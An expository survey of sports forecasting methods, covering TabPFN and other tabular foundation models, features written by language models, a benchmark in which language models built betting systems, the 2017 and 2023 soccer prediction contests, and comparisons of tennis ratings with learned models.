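A newer kind of network does most of its learning before it sees the user's data. The best-known example is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies it to explosives, explains that TabPFN's developers trained it only on artificial tables. They generated the tables from random systems of causes and effects to cover a wide variety of realistic data. Google trained its TabFM model in a similar way on hundreds of millions of artificial tables. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* explains that this was partly because companies' real tables often contain sensitive information.

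During this training, the network sees rows with their answers and predicts the missing answers for other rows, so it learns a general method for making predictions from a table. To forecast a match, the user gives it past matches with their results and the new match without one, and it returns the probabilities without changing its weights. *TabPFN* (2025), written for statisticians, describes this as approximate Bayesian inference. The artificial tables act as a prior, a set of beliefs about which patterns are plausible, and the past matches update it.

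TabPFN could help when data is sparse. An ordinary network has to learn hundreds of weights from a league's own matches, while TabPFN's weights are already trained, so it only has to infer which kind of pattern from its training the matches resemble. People still make choices, but more general ones, since they design the generator of artificial training tables instead of a formula for soccer.

*TabArena* splits its data sets at random. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 methods on 142 data sets and adds harder tests by splitting some of the data sets by time, as a sports test should, and others by group, so that the test rows come from, say, a hospital absent from the training data. Pretrained models were clearly the best on half of the data sets and matched the best conventional method on another fifth. They did best on small tables with random splits. They were also competitive on time-split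 tables with up to 100,000 rows, but fell behind on larger tables and on grouped data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so the unfavourable results are more convincing than the favourable ones.

Prior Labs has since released a stronger version, which ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, according to the company's *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026). On time-based and grouped tests, tuned networks still lead overall, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Thirty Premier League seasons make about 11,600 rows, so most single-league forecasts use tables well under that limit.

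The size of the advantage varies in tests on particular fields. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 medical tasks and found that established methods performed as well. A good average on benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee a gain in sport.

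There is little evidence from sport. Davis, Robberechts and Martens, of KU Leuven, report that an untuned TabPFN marginally outperformed a finely tuned XGBoost model in sports analytics. It also made accurate predictions from a fraction of the historical data, so they suggest that analysts could in theory build models for lower leagues from a handful of matches instead of waiting years for more.

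*Predicting a World Cup winner with TabPFN using a Monte Carlo simulation*, Kalfon's article for Prior Labs, describes a forecast of the 2026 World Cup. Kalfon gave TabPFN a table of past international matches and used its forecasts to simulate the tournament thousands of times. The inputs were Elo ratings, recent form, momentum and the two teams' past meetings, so the system combined hand-made features with a learned model. Kalfon reports that it picked the winner, but one correct pick is very weak evidence, since anyone who backed the right favourite also picked the winner. The article gives no scores for individual match forecasts, and no published test seems to have compared TabPFN with a plain rating formula and boosted trees on the same future matches.

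### Features written by language models

Language models can also generate features. In *Feature Generation Using LLMs* (Nourbakhsh, Alcaraz and Schommer, 2026), a language model used mathematical and logical operations to create new columns from the existing ones in a table. A selection algorithm then kept the sets of features that gave the best predictions. The new features improved the results on most of the eight data sets, which came from different fields. In soccer, such a feature might be a team's goals divided by the average number its opponents concede.

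These features are partly hand-made and partly learned. The language model proposes them from what people have written about a subject, but the choice among them depends on past results. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) uses the language model only to propose features, and a separate statistical model to estimate how useful each one will be and how uncertain that estimate is. The study also examines how a human expert's knowledge should guide the choice. Some useless features in a long list of proposals will look good by luck, which is also a danger when searching many thresholds in a tree.

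In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), language models built whole forecasting systems. Each of five models bet its way through the 2023–24 Premier League season five times, using programs it wrote itself. The models had match records back to 1993, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds. All five lost money on average. On the matches they bet on, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a log loss 0.016 worse than the bookmakers', and the other three were 0.054 to 0.080 worse. Bettors choose matches where they disagree with the odds, so these figures probably exaggerate how bad the forecasts were over the whole season.

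Many of the mistakes had little to do with the choice of algorithm. In 7 of the 25 runs, the results leaked into the tests or predictions. In 7 runs, some of which may have been the same ones, the agent never refitted its model during the season. In 22 runs, the agent had no general method for newly promoted clubs. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league records contained none of its matches. One agent noticed that its apparent advantage in Luton's matches was an error and wrote a rule never to bet on them. This hand-made rule inside a learned system was sensible, but the agent continued to bet on the other two promoted clubs.

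When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 papers on sports forecasting, it used Dixon and Coles's model more often but earned no more, though they tried this in only a few runs. They also graded the sophistication of each model's strategies on a 52-point scale, which they drew up after consulting people who had worked at betting funds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with about a quarter of the points. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. A language model could also be asked for a new rating formula to replace Elo, but no one seems to have published a test of that yet.

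Any such test has to prevent a new kind of leakage, because a language model's training data may cover the matches it is supposed to forecast. During one run, GPT-5.4 output Burnley's 3–0 loss to Manchester City, then generated a statement that it had to rely on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues point out that information about a season could also affect a formula less visibly. The 2023–24 season had unusually many goals and only 82 draws, against a historical average of 97. A language model trained on this information could produce a formula without the usual correction for draws. That formula would score well in the test without being any better for the next season. Checking the dates of the input data can't reveal this problem, so the test matches have to be later than the language model's training data.

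## Soccer: two open forecasting contests and what won them

Researchers who test a model on old matches can keep adjusting it until it fits the known results. A contest on future matches prevents this. Daniel Berrar, Werner Dubitzky and colleagues ran two such contests in soccer, in 2017 and 2023, and scored the forecasts by ranked probability score (RPS), where lower is better.

### The 2017 contest

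For the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, Dubitzky and colleagues released the results of 216,743 matches from 52 leagues in 35 countries. Each record contained only the season, the league, the date, the two teams and the score. Entrants could not use any other data, such as shots, line-ups or betting odds. They received the last results eight days before the deadline and had to forecast 206 matches, in which no team appeared twice.

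Nine outside teams took part. Three of the organisers, Berrar, Dubitzky and Philippe Lopes, also entered two models out of competition, and one of these had the best score. Hubáček, Šourek and Železný were the official winners, and Constantinou came second. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) describes the work of the team that came third.

| Entry | Algorithm | Main inputs | RPS | Correct picks |
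|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Nearest neighbours | Eight fitted ratings | 0.2054 | 107 |
| Hubáček and colleagues | Gradient-boosted trees | Pi-ratings and season statistics | 0.2063 | 108 |
| Constantinou | Bayesian network | Pi-ratings and form | 0.2083 | 106 |
| Tsokos and colleagues | Extended Bradley-Terry model | Season records and form | 0.2087 | 111 |
| League averages | None | Share of wins, draws and losses | 0.2255 | 93 |

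People designed the measures of team strength in all four of these methods, even though the methods look very different. Constantinou's system used pi-ratings, the hand-made home and away ratings. It learned only how to turn a rating difference into probabilities.

Hubáček and colleagues also used pi-ratings, along with a rating based on PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. They added many common statistics, including each team's percentage of wins and draws over the current and last two seasons, the average and spread of its goals, and its points gap to the top five and bottom five teams in the table. Gradient-boosted trees then learned how to combine these inputs. Yeung and colleagues later reused several of the statistics.

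Tsokos and colleagues started from the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo. They calculated each team's strength from features with learned weights, instead of fitting a separate constant for each team. The features included points per match this season, points and goals last season, points from the last three matches, days since the previous match, and whether the team had just been promoted or relegated.

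The order of the top four means little. If two entrants' forecasts typically differ by shifting about five percentage points between the home win and the away win, the difference between their scores over 206 matches has a standard error of about 0.003, roughly the gap between first and fourth place. The fourth-place team also picked the most winners. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, raises the same problem about the World Cup prediction contests that the mathematics department at York runs for its members, where the winner may have had the best probabilities or just good luck.

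These four beat the league averages by five or six times the gap between them, so that lead is more secure. Five of the nine outside entries did worse than the league averages, and the last three scored 0.398, 0.4515 and 0.4515. Multiplied by 206, these scores give totals of 82, 93 and 93. Such whole numbers suggest that the three teams gave one result 100% in every match, because a forecast of that kind always scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Giving each result a one-third chance, which MacKay treats as the baseline to beat, would have scored 0.234, far better than the three teams.

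### Ratings fitted to past scores

The organisers' best entry used a rating system of their own, which is similar to Elo but predicts goals. Each team has four ratings: attack at home, defensive weakness at home, attack away and defensive weakness away. The goals that the home side should score are

expected home goals = 5 / (1 + e^(−β(A + W) − γ))

where A is the home side's home attack and W is the visitors' away weakness. A second formula of the same form, with its own β and γ, gives the visitors' expected goals from their away attack and the home side's home weakness. The curve is S-shaped and never exceeds 5, a limit the organisers chose because teams rarely score more.

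After the match, each of the four ratings involved changes by

ω × (actual goals − expected goals)

and each has its own ω. The system therefore consists of six functions, two for expected goals and four for updates. It has eight constants to fit: two β, two γ and four ω.

Arsenal's home match against Manchester City on 2 April 2017 ended 2–2. The ratings changed like this:

| Rating | Before | Expected goals | Actual goals | After |
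|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal's home attack | 2.11 | 1.59 | 2 | 2.16 |
| Arsenal's home weakness | −0.71 | 1.37 | 2 | −0.60 |
| City's away attack | 1.88 | 1.37 | 2 | 1.94 |
| City's away weakness | −0.60 | 1.59 | 2 | −0.56 |

Both sides scored more than expected, so both attacks look stronger and both defences look weaker. In an Elo system, a draw between these teams would have raised one team's rating and lowered the other's.

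An algorithm fitted the eight constants separately for each league. It tried up to 10,000 sets of constants, ran through the league's matches in order with each set, and kept the set that predicted goals best. This was so slow that the organisers used only matches since 2013 from the leagues in the contest, a total of 31,318 matches, or 14% of the data.

Because the ratings alone don't give the probability of a draw, the organisers used a nearest-neighbour method, one of the simplest learned models. It finds the 70 past matches with the most similar ratings and uses the shares of home wins, draws and away wins among them as the forecast, so it needs no formula for draws. If 47 were home wins, 13 were draws and 10 were away wins, the forecast is 67%, 19% and 14%.

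So people chose the four ratings, the S-shaped curve and the form of the updates, while the constants and the probabilities were estimated from the data. The ratings were also easier to use for teams with few earlier results. A rating can start at zero and become more accurate with each match, but a model that needs a team's last nine matches has gaps to fill. Five contest matches involved teams with fewer than nine earlier results in the data, and the organisers filled these gaps in their other model with league averages.

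### Were the ratings or the algorithm responsible?

The other model, which came fifth with a score of 0.2149, used gradient-boosted trees, a more powerful algorithm than nearest neighbours, but it had no ratings. Its 72 inputs described each team's last nine matches by goals scored, goals conceded, the opponent's recent goal difference and the venue.

After the deadline, the organisers tried both algorithms with both sets of inputs, training them on nearly the same matches:

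| Inputs | Algorithm | RPS on about 3,100 held-out matches | RPS on the 206 contest matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last nine matches | Nearest neighbours | 0.2174 | 0.2164 |
| Last nine matches | Boosted trees | 0.2113 | 0.2152 |
| Fitted ratings | Nearest neighbours | 0.2088 | 0.2059 |
| Fitted ratings | Boosted trees | 0.2060 | 0.2023 |

The organisers concluded that success depends far more on how well a model incorporates knowledge of soccer than on the choice of algorithm. This looks right on the contest matches, where changing the inputs improved the score by 0.011 to 0.013, compared with only 0.001 to 0.004 from changing the algorithm.

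There are 15 times as many held-out matches, and they give a less one-sided result. Better inputs gained 0.005 to 0.009, and the better algorithm gained 0.003 to 0.006. The algorithm mattered most with the 72 inputs because nearest neighbours counts a difference in any input as a difference between matches. Irrelevant inputs therefore make it choose poor comparisons, while trees can ignore them. Good ratings reduce the need for a powerful algorithm, but boosted trees still did better than nearest neighbours when both used the ratings.

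The ratings also draw on years of matches, whereas the 72 inputs cover only the last nine. The organisers had tried 3, 6, 9 and 12 matches and chose nine partly because it fit their intuition about soccer. Some of the ratings' advantage may come from the longer match history rather than the expert design.

More data didn't make up for the weaker inputs. The boosted trees in the contest scored 0.2149 after training on about 207,000 matches, while the later version, with the same kind of inputs, scored 0.2152 after training on about 31,000.

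### The 2023 contest

The second contest was larger. The organisers released 302,691 past results and asked for forecasts of 736 matches in the second half of April 2023. They scored the forecasts for 714 of them. This time, entrants could use any public data. In *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024) describe the contest and their own entries, which again used only past scores.

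They replaced the ratings with three simpler averages for each team, calculated over its last n league matches: goals scored, goals conceded and position in a league table based on recent matches. This gave six features per match. They treated all seasons of a league as one long season, so a club that had been relegated and promoted again resumed its old record.

| Forecast | Features | RPS |
|---|---|---|
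| Bookmakers' average odds | – | 0.2063 |
| Small neural network (late) | 6 | 0.2113 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6 | 0.2117 |
| Nearest neighbours, retuned (late) | 6 | 0.2122 |
| Ordinal forest | 18 | 0.2150 |
| Naive Bayes, best three features (late) | 3 | 0.2155 |
| Ordinal forest | 6 | 0.2186 |
| Both teams' records this season | – | 0.2199 |
| League averages this season | – | 0.2242 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 | 0.2247 |
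| Naive Bayes (late) | 18 | 0.2689 |

"Late" means that the organisers finished the model after the deadline, so those scores lack the protection that a contest provides. Nearest neighbours was the best of the models they submitted on time. It used six averages of past scores and results, and beat the league averages by 0.0125, about 70% of the bookmakers' margin of 0.0179.

The neural network was tiny, with 24 constants per league, whereas a logistic regression on the same six features would have 14. For each of the three results, it took a weighted sum of the features, put it through an S-shaped curve and rescaled it. It then converted the three values into probabilities. It was closer to a regression than to the networks usually called deep learning. Its lead of 0.0004 over nearest neighbours is much too small to matter.

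The most surprising result is how large n, the number of past matches in each average, turned out to be. According to Berrar and colleagues, common soccer knowledge suggests 5 to 15. They used the data to choose n from a range of 9 to 100, and the values chosen for the submitted model averaged 56, with 60 for the English Premier League. In 60 matches, a Premier League team meets each opponent about three times, so easy and hard fixtures largely cancel out. This probably explains why plain averages did so well without correcting for opponents' strength.

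In this case, the experts chose good quantities to measure but would have set a poor constant. Tuning did not always help, however. Choosing the constants for the retuned nearest-neighbour model, including a new n for each league, took about two weeks of computing, and the model scored slightly worse than the original.

### The outside entries

In the organisers' ranking of 28 forecasts, outside entries took second, third and fifth place, with scores between those of the bookmakers and the submitted nearest-neighbour model. Berrar and colleagues don't name these entrants or describe their methods. This is a serious gap because three of the most successful models could have been of any kind.

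Mendes-Neves, Baghoussi and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches through Distributions*, describe an outside entry that scored 0.216, which covers nearly half the distance from the league averages to the bookmakers. It begins with plain Elo ratings, using a K-factor of 32, the usual scale of 400 and no home bonus. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Linear regressions estimate from the two Elo ratings how many shots each side will have and how many goals it will score per shot.
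2. Further regressions estimate how far off those figures are likely to be.
3. A simulation draws a number of shots and a quality for each shot, and decides at random which ones become goals.
4. After many simulated matches, the share of home wins, draws and away wins becomes the forecast.

The contest data did not include shots, so Mendes-Neves and colleagues fitted the regressions to another public data set. Their entry is a hybrid, in which people chose every constant in the rating and the rest was fitted to data. The regressions account for home advantage by estimating home and away shots separately.

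Mendes-Neves and colleagues used linear regression because they were short of time. On their validation matches, it scored 0.215, while a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method each scored 0.213. So with Elo ratings as the only inputs, the more flexible algorithms gained little. The team also found a systematic error in the model's draw probabilities, and their contest entry still contained that error.

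Yeung and colleagues' model scored 0.2195 in the 2023 contest, much worse than their earlier tests had suggested. They had first identified CatBoost with pi-ratings as the best choice for forecasting wins, draws and losses. They then built a deep network that uses each team's last five matches, and it beat the 2017 entrants in validation.

A simple formula did almost as well, scoring 0.2199. It estimates the chance of a home win as the average of the home team's share of wins this season and the visitors' share of losses, and it estimates the chances of a draw and an away win in the same way. It ignores home advantage.

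Yeung and colleagues report a rank of 16th, but their score would be 20th in Berrar and colleagues' published ranking. These ranks can both be correct because the published ranking also includes four late models with better scores. Similarly, the submitted nearest-neighbour model is sixth if the late neural network is included and fifth if it is not.

Choosing the network's settings on the validation matches may not be the only reason the validation results were misleading, because scores on different matches are also hard to compare. When Berrar and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour model on each league separately, its RPS averaged 0.210, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between leagues. That standard deviation is three times the gap between first and fourth place in 2017, so a model can appear to beat an old winner just because its test leagues are more predictable.

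The organisers had a milder version of this problem. All six of their forest and naive Bayes models scored worse in the contest than on held-out matches. They had chosen those matches at random from all years, which they acknowledge can leak information about a team's later performance into training.

The contest shows that a network given a short list of recent matches can lose to a nearest-neighbours model using six long-term averages. It doesn't settle whether deep learning or boosted trees are better for soccer, because Yeung and colleagues have one contest score and there is no matching score for CatBoost with pi-ratings.

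### Does knowledge of soccer matter more than the algorithm?

After the 2023 contest, Berrar and colleagues repeated their conclusion that knowledge of soccer is the key, and added that simple algorithms do remarkably well against complex ones. Their naive Bayes models show most clearly how much the inputs can matter. With 18 features, the score was 0.2689, far worse than the league averages. Using only three of those features improved it to 0.2155.

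Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence. If a home side starts with a 45% chance of winning, and its scoring record is twice as common before home wins as before other results, its chance rises to 62%. But the 18 features include three versions of the scoring record, for all matches, home matches and away matches. If naive Bayes counts the same evidence three times, the chance rises to 87%, and the model becomes much too confident.

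Berrar and colleagues suggest another reason, that naive Bayes ignores the order of win, draw and loss. This can't be the main cause, because the three-feature version ignores the order too.

The improvement is also weak evidence that expert knowledge helps. The organisers designed the 18 features, but a computer found the best three by trying all 816 combinations on 30,000 held-out matches. The extra features did not hurt a different algorithm, the ordinal forest, which is a set of decision trees that takes the order of results into account. It scored 0.2150 with 18 features and 0.2186 with six.

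The evidence that simple algorithms beat complex ones is weaker still. Nearest neighbours and the neural network learned a separate model for each league, while the forests learned one model from all leagues. The organisers also had the forests predict 32 exact scorelines, which they ordered by hand from 6–0 to 0–5. They could use only 128 trees because more crashed the computer, and they did no further tuning. With these differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.2117 and 0.2150 is due to the algorithm.

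Berrar and colleagues were also surprised by how well simple forecasts did in the contest's other task, which was to predict exact scores. Forecasts that gave every match in a league the same score, such as 2–1, ranked ninth and tenth out of 26, ahead of the bookmakers in 14th. These rankings are mostly an effect of the measure, which was based on squared errors in goals.

Squared error is lowest for a forecast near the average, but the organisers had taken the most likely score from the odds. If a team's goals follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.6, the most likely number is 1, but forecasting 2 gives a lower average squared error (1.76, against 1.96 for forecasting 1). Mendes-Neves and colleagues similarly complain that the measure rewards playing safe with a forecast of 1–1. The ranking for exact scores is therefore poor evidence that simple models forecast soccer as well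 as bookmakers do.

Every successful entry with a published method used inputs that people had designed to measure team strength, and several quite different algorithms got similar scores with such inputs. No entry is known to have done well by learning from raw results alone, but hardly anyone tried. The closest attempts were the organisers' boosted trees, which used each team's last nine matches, and the deep network of Yeung and colleagues, which used the last five. Both took their data in columns that people had designed. A fair test would train a network on each team's whole history, including its opponents' histories, and let it learn its own ratings.

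### Later results on the same matches

The 2017 data are still public, and several researchers have reported better scores on them than the contest entrants achieved. The organisers, for example, scored 0.2023 using boosted trees with fitted ratings. They chose the model's settings using earlier matches, but they already knew the results of the 206 contest matches.

Berrar and colleagues also mention a re-analysis by Razali and colleagues, who combined pi-ratings with the neural network TabNet and reported beating the top entrants. Bunker and colleagues list an even lower score, 0.1925, for CatBoost with pi-ratings.

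Testing models on matches whose results are already known can bias the published scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose that ten researchers each test one model on the 206 matches, and that the models are equally good but their forecasts differ as much as in the earlier calculation. The best of the ten will beat the average one by about 0.003 through luck alone, and it is the model most likely to be published.

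This kind of luck is too small to explain a score of 0.1925. Forecasts based on league averages score between 0.22 and 0.23 on matches like these, so CatBoost would have improved on them by about 0.03. In 2023, the bookmakers improved on them by only 0.018, even though they knew about injuries and line-ups. The matches in the re-analysis may have been unusually easy to forecast, or some ratings may have already included the result of the match being forecast. Anyone relying on such a score should first check that every rating dates from before kickoff and then repeat the test on new matches.

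## Tennis: ratings and learned models on the same matches

Singles tennis is simpler than soccer, where forecasts have to allow for draws, home advantage and changing line-ups. A comparison between a rating and a learned model in tennis therefore depends mainly on how well each one measures players' strength. Public records of men's professional matches go back to 1968. As Clegg and Cartlidge point out, players meet all year round on several surfaces, so results accumulate quickly.

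Plain Elo gives the same forecast for best-of-three and best-of-five matches, but the stronger player is more likely to win the longer format. Men play best of five sets at the four Grand Slam tournaments and best of three elsewhere. If the stronger player has a 60% chance of winning each set, and the sets are independent, that player wins 64.8% of best-of-three matches and 68.3% of best-of-five matches.

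### Eleven models on one season

In *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, Kovalchik (2016) tested 11 published forecasting methods on 2,395 men's matches from 2014, including an average of bookmakers' odds and an Elo system from the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight. FiveThirtyEight set K by the formula 250/(m + 5)^0.4, where m is the number of matches the player has already played. K is 131 for a player's first match, 50 after 50 matches and 21 after 500.

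| Method | Correct picks | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds of seven bookmakers | 72% | 0.55 |
| Elo, whole careers | 70% | 0.59 |
| Elo, results since January 2013 | 67% | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on official rankings | 67% | 0.60 |
| Regression on rankings, prize money and other inputs | 68% | 0.61 |
| Chances of winning a point, adjusted for opponents | 67% | 0.63 |
| Bradley-Terry model, one year of results | 62% | 0.67 |

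The higher-ranked player won 68.1% of these matches. Always picking that player would have been at least as accurate as every method except whole-career Elo and the odds. Giving that player a 68.1% chance every time would have scored a log loss of 0.626, better than the last two rows of the table.

When Elo used only recent results, it was no better than a regression on the official rankings. Its advantage came from using players' whole careers, and only in matches without a top-30 player. In those matches, the longer records raised its accuracy from 59% to 64%, probably because lower-ranked players play fewer matches at this level in a year. In matches involving a top-30 player, Elo picked 75% of winners whether it used recent results or whole careers.

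The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve as Elo, but it did poorly because the version Kovalchik tested learns from games won rather than matches won. A player who wins 55% of the games in a typical match wins far more than 55% of matches, so the model's forecasts were much too close to 50%. On average, it gave the higher-ranked player less than a 55% chance of winning. The error was in the form of the model, and a second year of data didn't fix it.

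Extra facts about the players added little accuracy. A regression on rankings, age, height and handedness picked 67% of winners, the same as the regression on rankings alone. When Clegg and Cartlidge later gave their neural network height, weight, date of birth and handedness, its forecasts became slightly worse.

Age may be a more useful predictor if a person transforms it first. Buhamra and Groll (2025), in *Statistical enhanced learning for modeling and prediction tennis matches*, measured how far each player's age was from 30, roughly the age at which players are thought to peak. A 25-year-old usually has an advantage over a 20-year-old, but a 40-year-old has a disadvantage against a 35-year-old. A regression on the age gap alone has to treat these two cases alike because the gap is five years in both.

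### Weighted Elo

Plain Elo also treats a 6–0, 6–0 win the same as a 7–6, 7–6 win. Angelini, Candila and De Angelis (2022), in *Weighted Elo rating for tennis match predictions*, changed this by multiplying each update by the winner's share of the games:

K × (S − E) × (winner's games / all games)

They give these examples, where E is the winner's expected score before the match:

| E | Score | Winner's share | Gain in Elo | Gain in Weighted Elo |
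|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6–0, 6–0 | 1.00 | 0.40 K | 0.40 K |
| 0.60 | 7–6, 7–6 | 0.54 | 0.40 K | 0.22 K |
| 0.95 | 0–6, 7–6, 7–6 | 0.44 | 0.05 K | 0.02 K |

In the last match the winner took fewer games than the loser, but still gained rating points.

Angelini and colleagues report that Weighted Elo picked 78.2% of winners in 19,123 men's matches from 2012 to 2020, against 77.9% for plain Elo. Both figures are too high to believe. For 2014, they report 78.7% for plain Elo, or about 1,770 correct picks in 2,250 matches. Kovalchik used the same formula for K in the same season and got about 1,680 right in 2,395 matches. Leaving out difficult matches can't increase the number of correct picks, so the test probably has a flaw. Their simulated bets also lost money at average odds, which would be surprising if the system picked winners so much more often than bookmakers do.

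Clegg and Cartlidge's test on recent men's and women's matches is more reliable. Weighted Elo, which uses the scoreline, picked 65.8% of winners with a Brier score of 0.214. Plain Elo picked 65.3% with a Brier score of 0.217. So the scoreline seems to help a little.

Some of this gain may come from smaller rating updates rather than from the scoreline. The winner of a 6–4, 6–3 match takes 63% of the games, so Weighted Elo makes smaller updates than plain Elo with the same K. Smaller updates make ratings less noisy, which could improve the forecasts on its own. Comparing Weighted Elo with plain Elo at a K about a third lower would separate the two effects.

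Plain Elo's accuracy was 70% in Kovalchik's test but 65.3% here, although both tests used FiveThirtyEight's version. Women's matches aren't the main reason for the gap, since accuracy on men's matches alone was about 66%. The choice of matches can therefore change accuracy by a few points, so only comparisons on the same matches can show which method is better.

### Learned models that used the odds

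Bunker and colleagues compared Elo ratings with five learned models in *A comparative evaluation of Elo ratings- and machine learning-based methods* (2024). They trained the models on men's matches from 2006, tested them on matches from 2007, added those matches to the training data, and continued in this way until 2020. Logistic regression and alternating decision trees picked more winners than Elo and about as many as the betting odds. An alternating decision tree adds up scores for the answers to several yes-or-no questions about a match and uses the total to pick the winner.

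One of the questions in their tree used the difference between the two players' average odds, so the learned models had access to the bookmakers' opinion and Elo did not. A tree with the single question "Does this player have the shorter odds?" would always pick the bookmakers' favourite and match the accuracy of the odds, so these models should have at least matched it too. The study shows that odds contain information that Elo lacks, but it can't show that learning from past results works better than a rating formula.

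Ünal's 2023 thesis at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, *Tenis Maç Sonucu Tahminleme*, supports this reading. Its gradient-boosted trees predicted 70.5% of winners correctly, and their most useful input was the average win probability implied by the odds.

### Elo, trees and neural networks without the odds

Poudel, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks*, compared an Elo system, ten standard learning algorithms and 17 neural networks without using the odds. They used men's matches from 1968 to 2024 and kept the most recent ones for testing. The learned models had 16 inputs, made up of the players' official rankings in several forms and match details such as the surface, round and number of sets. A hybrid model also used the two players' Elo ratings and the difference between them.

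| Best system of each kind | Correct picks | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 65.87% | 0.6234 | 0.0189 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 66.30% | 0.6192 | 0.0142 |
| Neural network | 66.22% | 0.6187 | 0.0077 |
| Hybrid (AdaBoost with Elo ratings) | 67.52% | 0.6154 | 0.0089 |

AdaBoost is an older form of boosting, in which each new tree concentrates on the matches that earlier trees got wrong.

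All 17 networks picked the winner in between 66.15% and 66.22% of matches, although Poudel and colleagues report that the largest had 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Extra parameters didn't help because the networks had only 16 inputs, most of which describe rankings or the type of event. However, the reported sizes can't all be right. Poudel and colleagues list eight layers of 768 units for networks with 207,000, 1.3 million and 21 million parameters, but a plain network of that shape has about 4 million. The lack of benefit from size is plausible, but the range of sizes they tested is uncertain.

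The networks were the best calibrated. Their predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the boosted trees and 1.9 for Elo. However, their log loss was only 0.0005 better than that of the trees, so the calibration advantage matters less than it seems. The hybrid was slightly less well calibrated than the networks but had a clearly better log loss, because it was better at distinguishing stronger players from weaker ones.

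A simple adjustment can also fix a rating system's poor calibration. The rating model in *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026) was overconfident about strong favourites, who won 91.0% of the time against an average forecast of 93.4%. Dividing all its rating gaps by about 1.18 made the forecasts accurate to within 0.6 percentage points at every level of confidence. In an Elo formula, this would mean replacing the 400 with about 470, close to the 500 that Sonas found for chess.

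### Where the hybrid's gain came from

Adding Elo ratings improved all three algorithms that Poudel and colleagues tried as hybrids. Logistic regression rose from 65.82% to 67.45%, a similar linear method from 65.81% to 67.38%, and AdaBoost from 65.87% to 67.52%. Poudel and colleagues also cite Buhamra and Groll's study of 5,013 Grand Slam matches as earlier evidence that Elo ratings improve learned models.

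Part of this gain must come from extra information. Without Elo, the learned models had the official rankings but no match histories. The rankings are also a hand-made formula, which adds up points from the last 52 weeks, with more points for later rounds and bigger tournaments, but does not adjust for the opponents' strength. Elo ratings adjust for every opponent and also use older results.

A model given only official rankings can't learn that a player is stronger than his ranking suggests, however powerful the model is. In September 2018, for example, Novak Djokovic was sixth in the official ranking, mainly because of an absence early in the year, while Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer were first and second. Angelini and colleagues note that Weighted Elo had Djokovic ahead of both, and that he led the official ranking about two months later.

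When both models used Elo ratings, logistic regression did almost as well as AdaBoost, and the difference of 0.07 points could easily be luck. So the useful learning was mostly in weighting Elo, the rankings and the match details, and AdaBoost added little beyond that.

Of the algorithms Poudel and colleagues tested without Elo ratings, gradient-boosted trees did best, but the researchers didn't try adding Elo to them. They argue that such trees already make good use of rankings, which would make Elo's contribution hard to isolate. Elo contains information that the rankings lack, though, so the trees could have gained from it too. The test would have been easy to run, and without it nobody knows whether the best hybrid is better than a simple regression.

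The study's observation counts are also inconsistent. Poudel and colleagues describe 133,138 matches, each entered twice, once from each player's point of view, which makes 266,276 observations. But their training, validation and test sets add up to 495,374. They say the test set is 17.5% of the data, and its 86,691 observations are 17.5% of the larger total, so they may have run the models on a different set of matches from the one they describe.

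If each test match appears twice, the test set contains only about 43,000 separate matches, and the study's tests overstate the significance of its results. The hybrid's 1.2-point lead over the boosted trees is large enough to remain significant, but the networks' 0.35-point lead over Elo is less certain. If the networks and Elo disagreed on 10% of matches, that lead would be a little over two standard errors.

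The Elo system in this comparison was also probably weaker than it could have been. Poudel and colleagues call it tuned, but they describe no search for better constants. The ones they use are round numbers, such as a K of 32 for ordinary tournaments and 48 for Grand Slams. Unlike in FiveThirtyEight's version, K doesn't fall as a player gains experience.

Each player also has a separate rating for each surface, so a win on clay doesn't affect the forecast for a hard court. Clegg and Cartlidge used an algorithm to set how much a result on one surface should count on another. The weights were 41% between hard courts and clay, 40% between clay and grass, and 22% between hard courts and grass. Removing these links worsened their network's Brier score by 0.0043, more than the gap between plain and Weighted Elo.

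Other evidence suggests that Elo should have beaten models based on rankings. *How well do Elo-based ratings predict professional tennis matches?*, by Vaughan Williams and colleagues, found that Elo gave better forecasts than the official rankings at five Grand Slam tournaments. The rating model in *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* picked 67.5% of winners in 188,771 men's matches, with a Brier score of 0.207. Poudel and colleagues' hybrid had almost exactly the same scores. The matches were different, so this doesn't prove that a better rating would have done as well as the hybrid, but it makes that quite likely.

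### Giving both sides the same results

The fairest way to compare a rating with a learned model is to give both the same past matches. Clegg and Cartlidge came close to this by training a neural network on the same kind of results that Weighted Elo uses, along with dates and surfaces. The network predicted 65.7% of winners correctly, almost exactly as many as Weighted Elo.

*Topological Data Analysis and Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Tennis Match Prediction* (2026) reported a similar result using a different way of learning from the network of past matches. Its random forest used mathematical descriptions of the network's shape and picked the winner in 66.2% of matches. The study suggests that the official rankings and simple measures of a player's place in the network already capture most of the network's structure.

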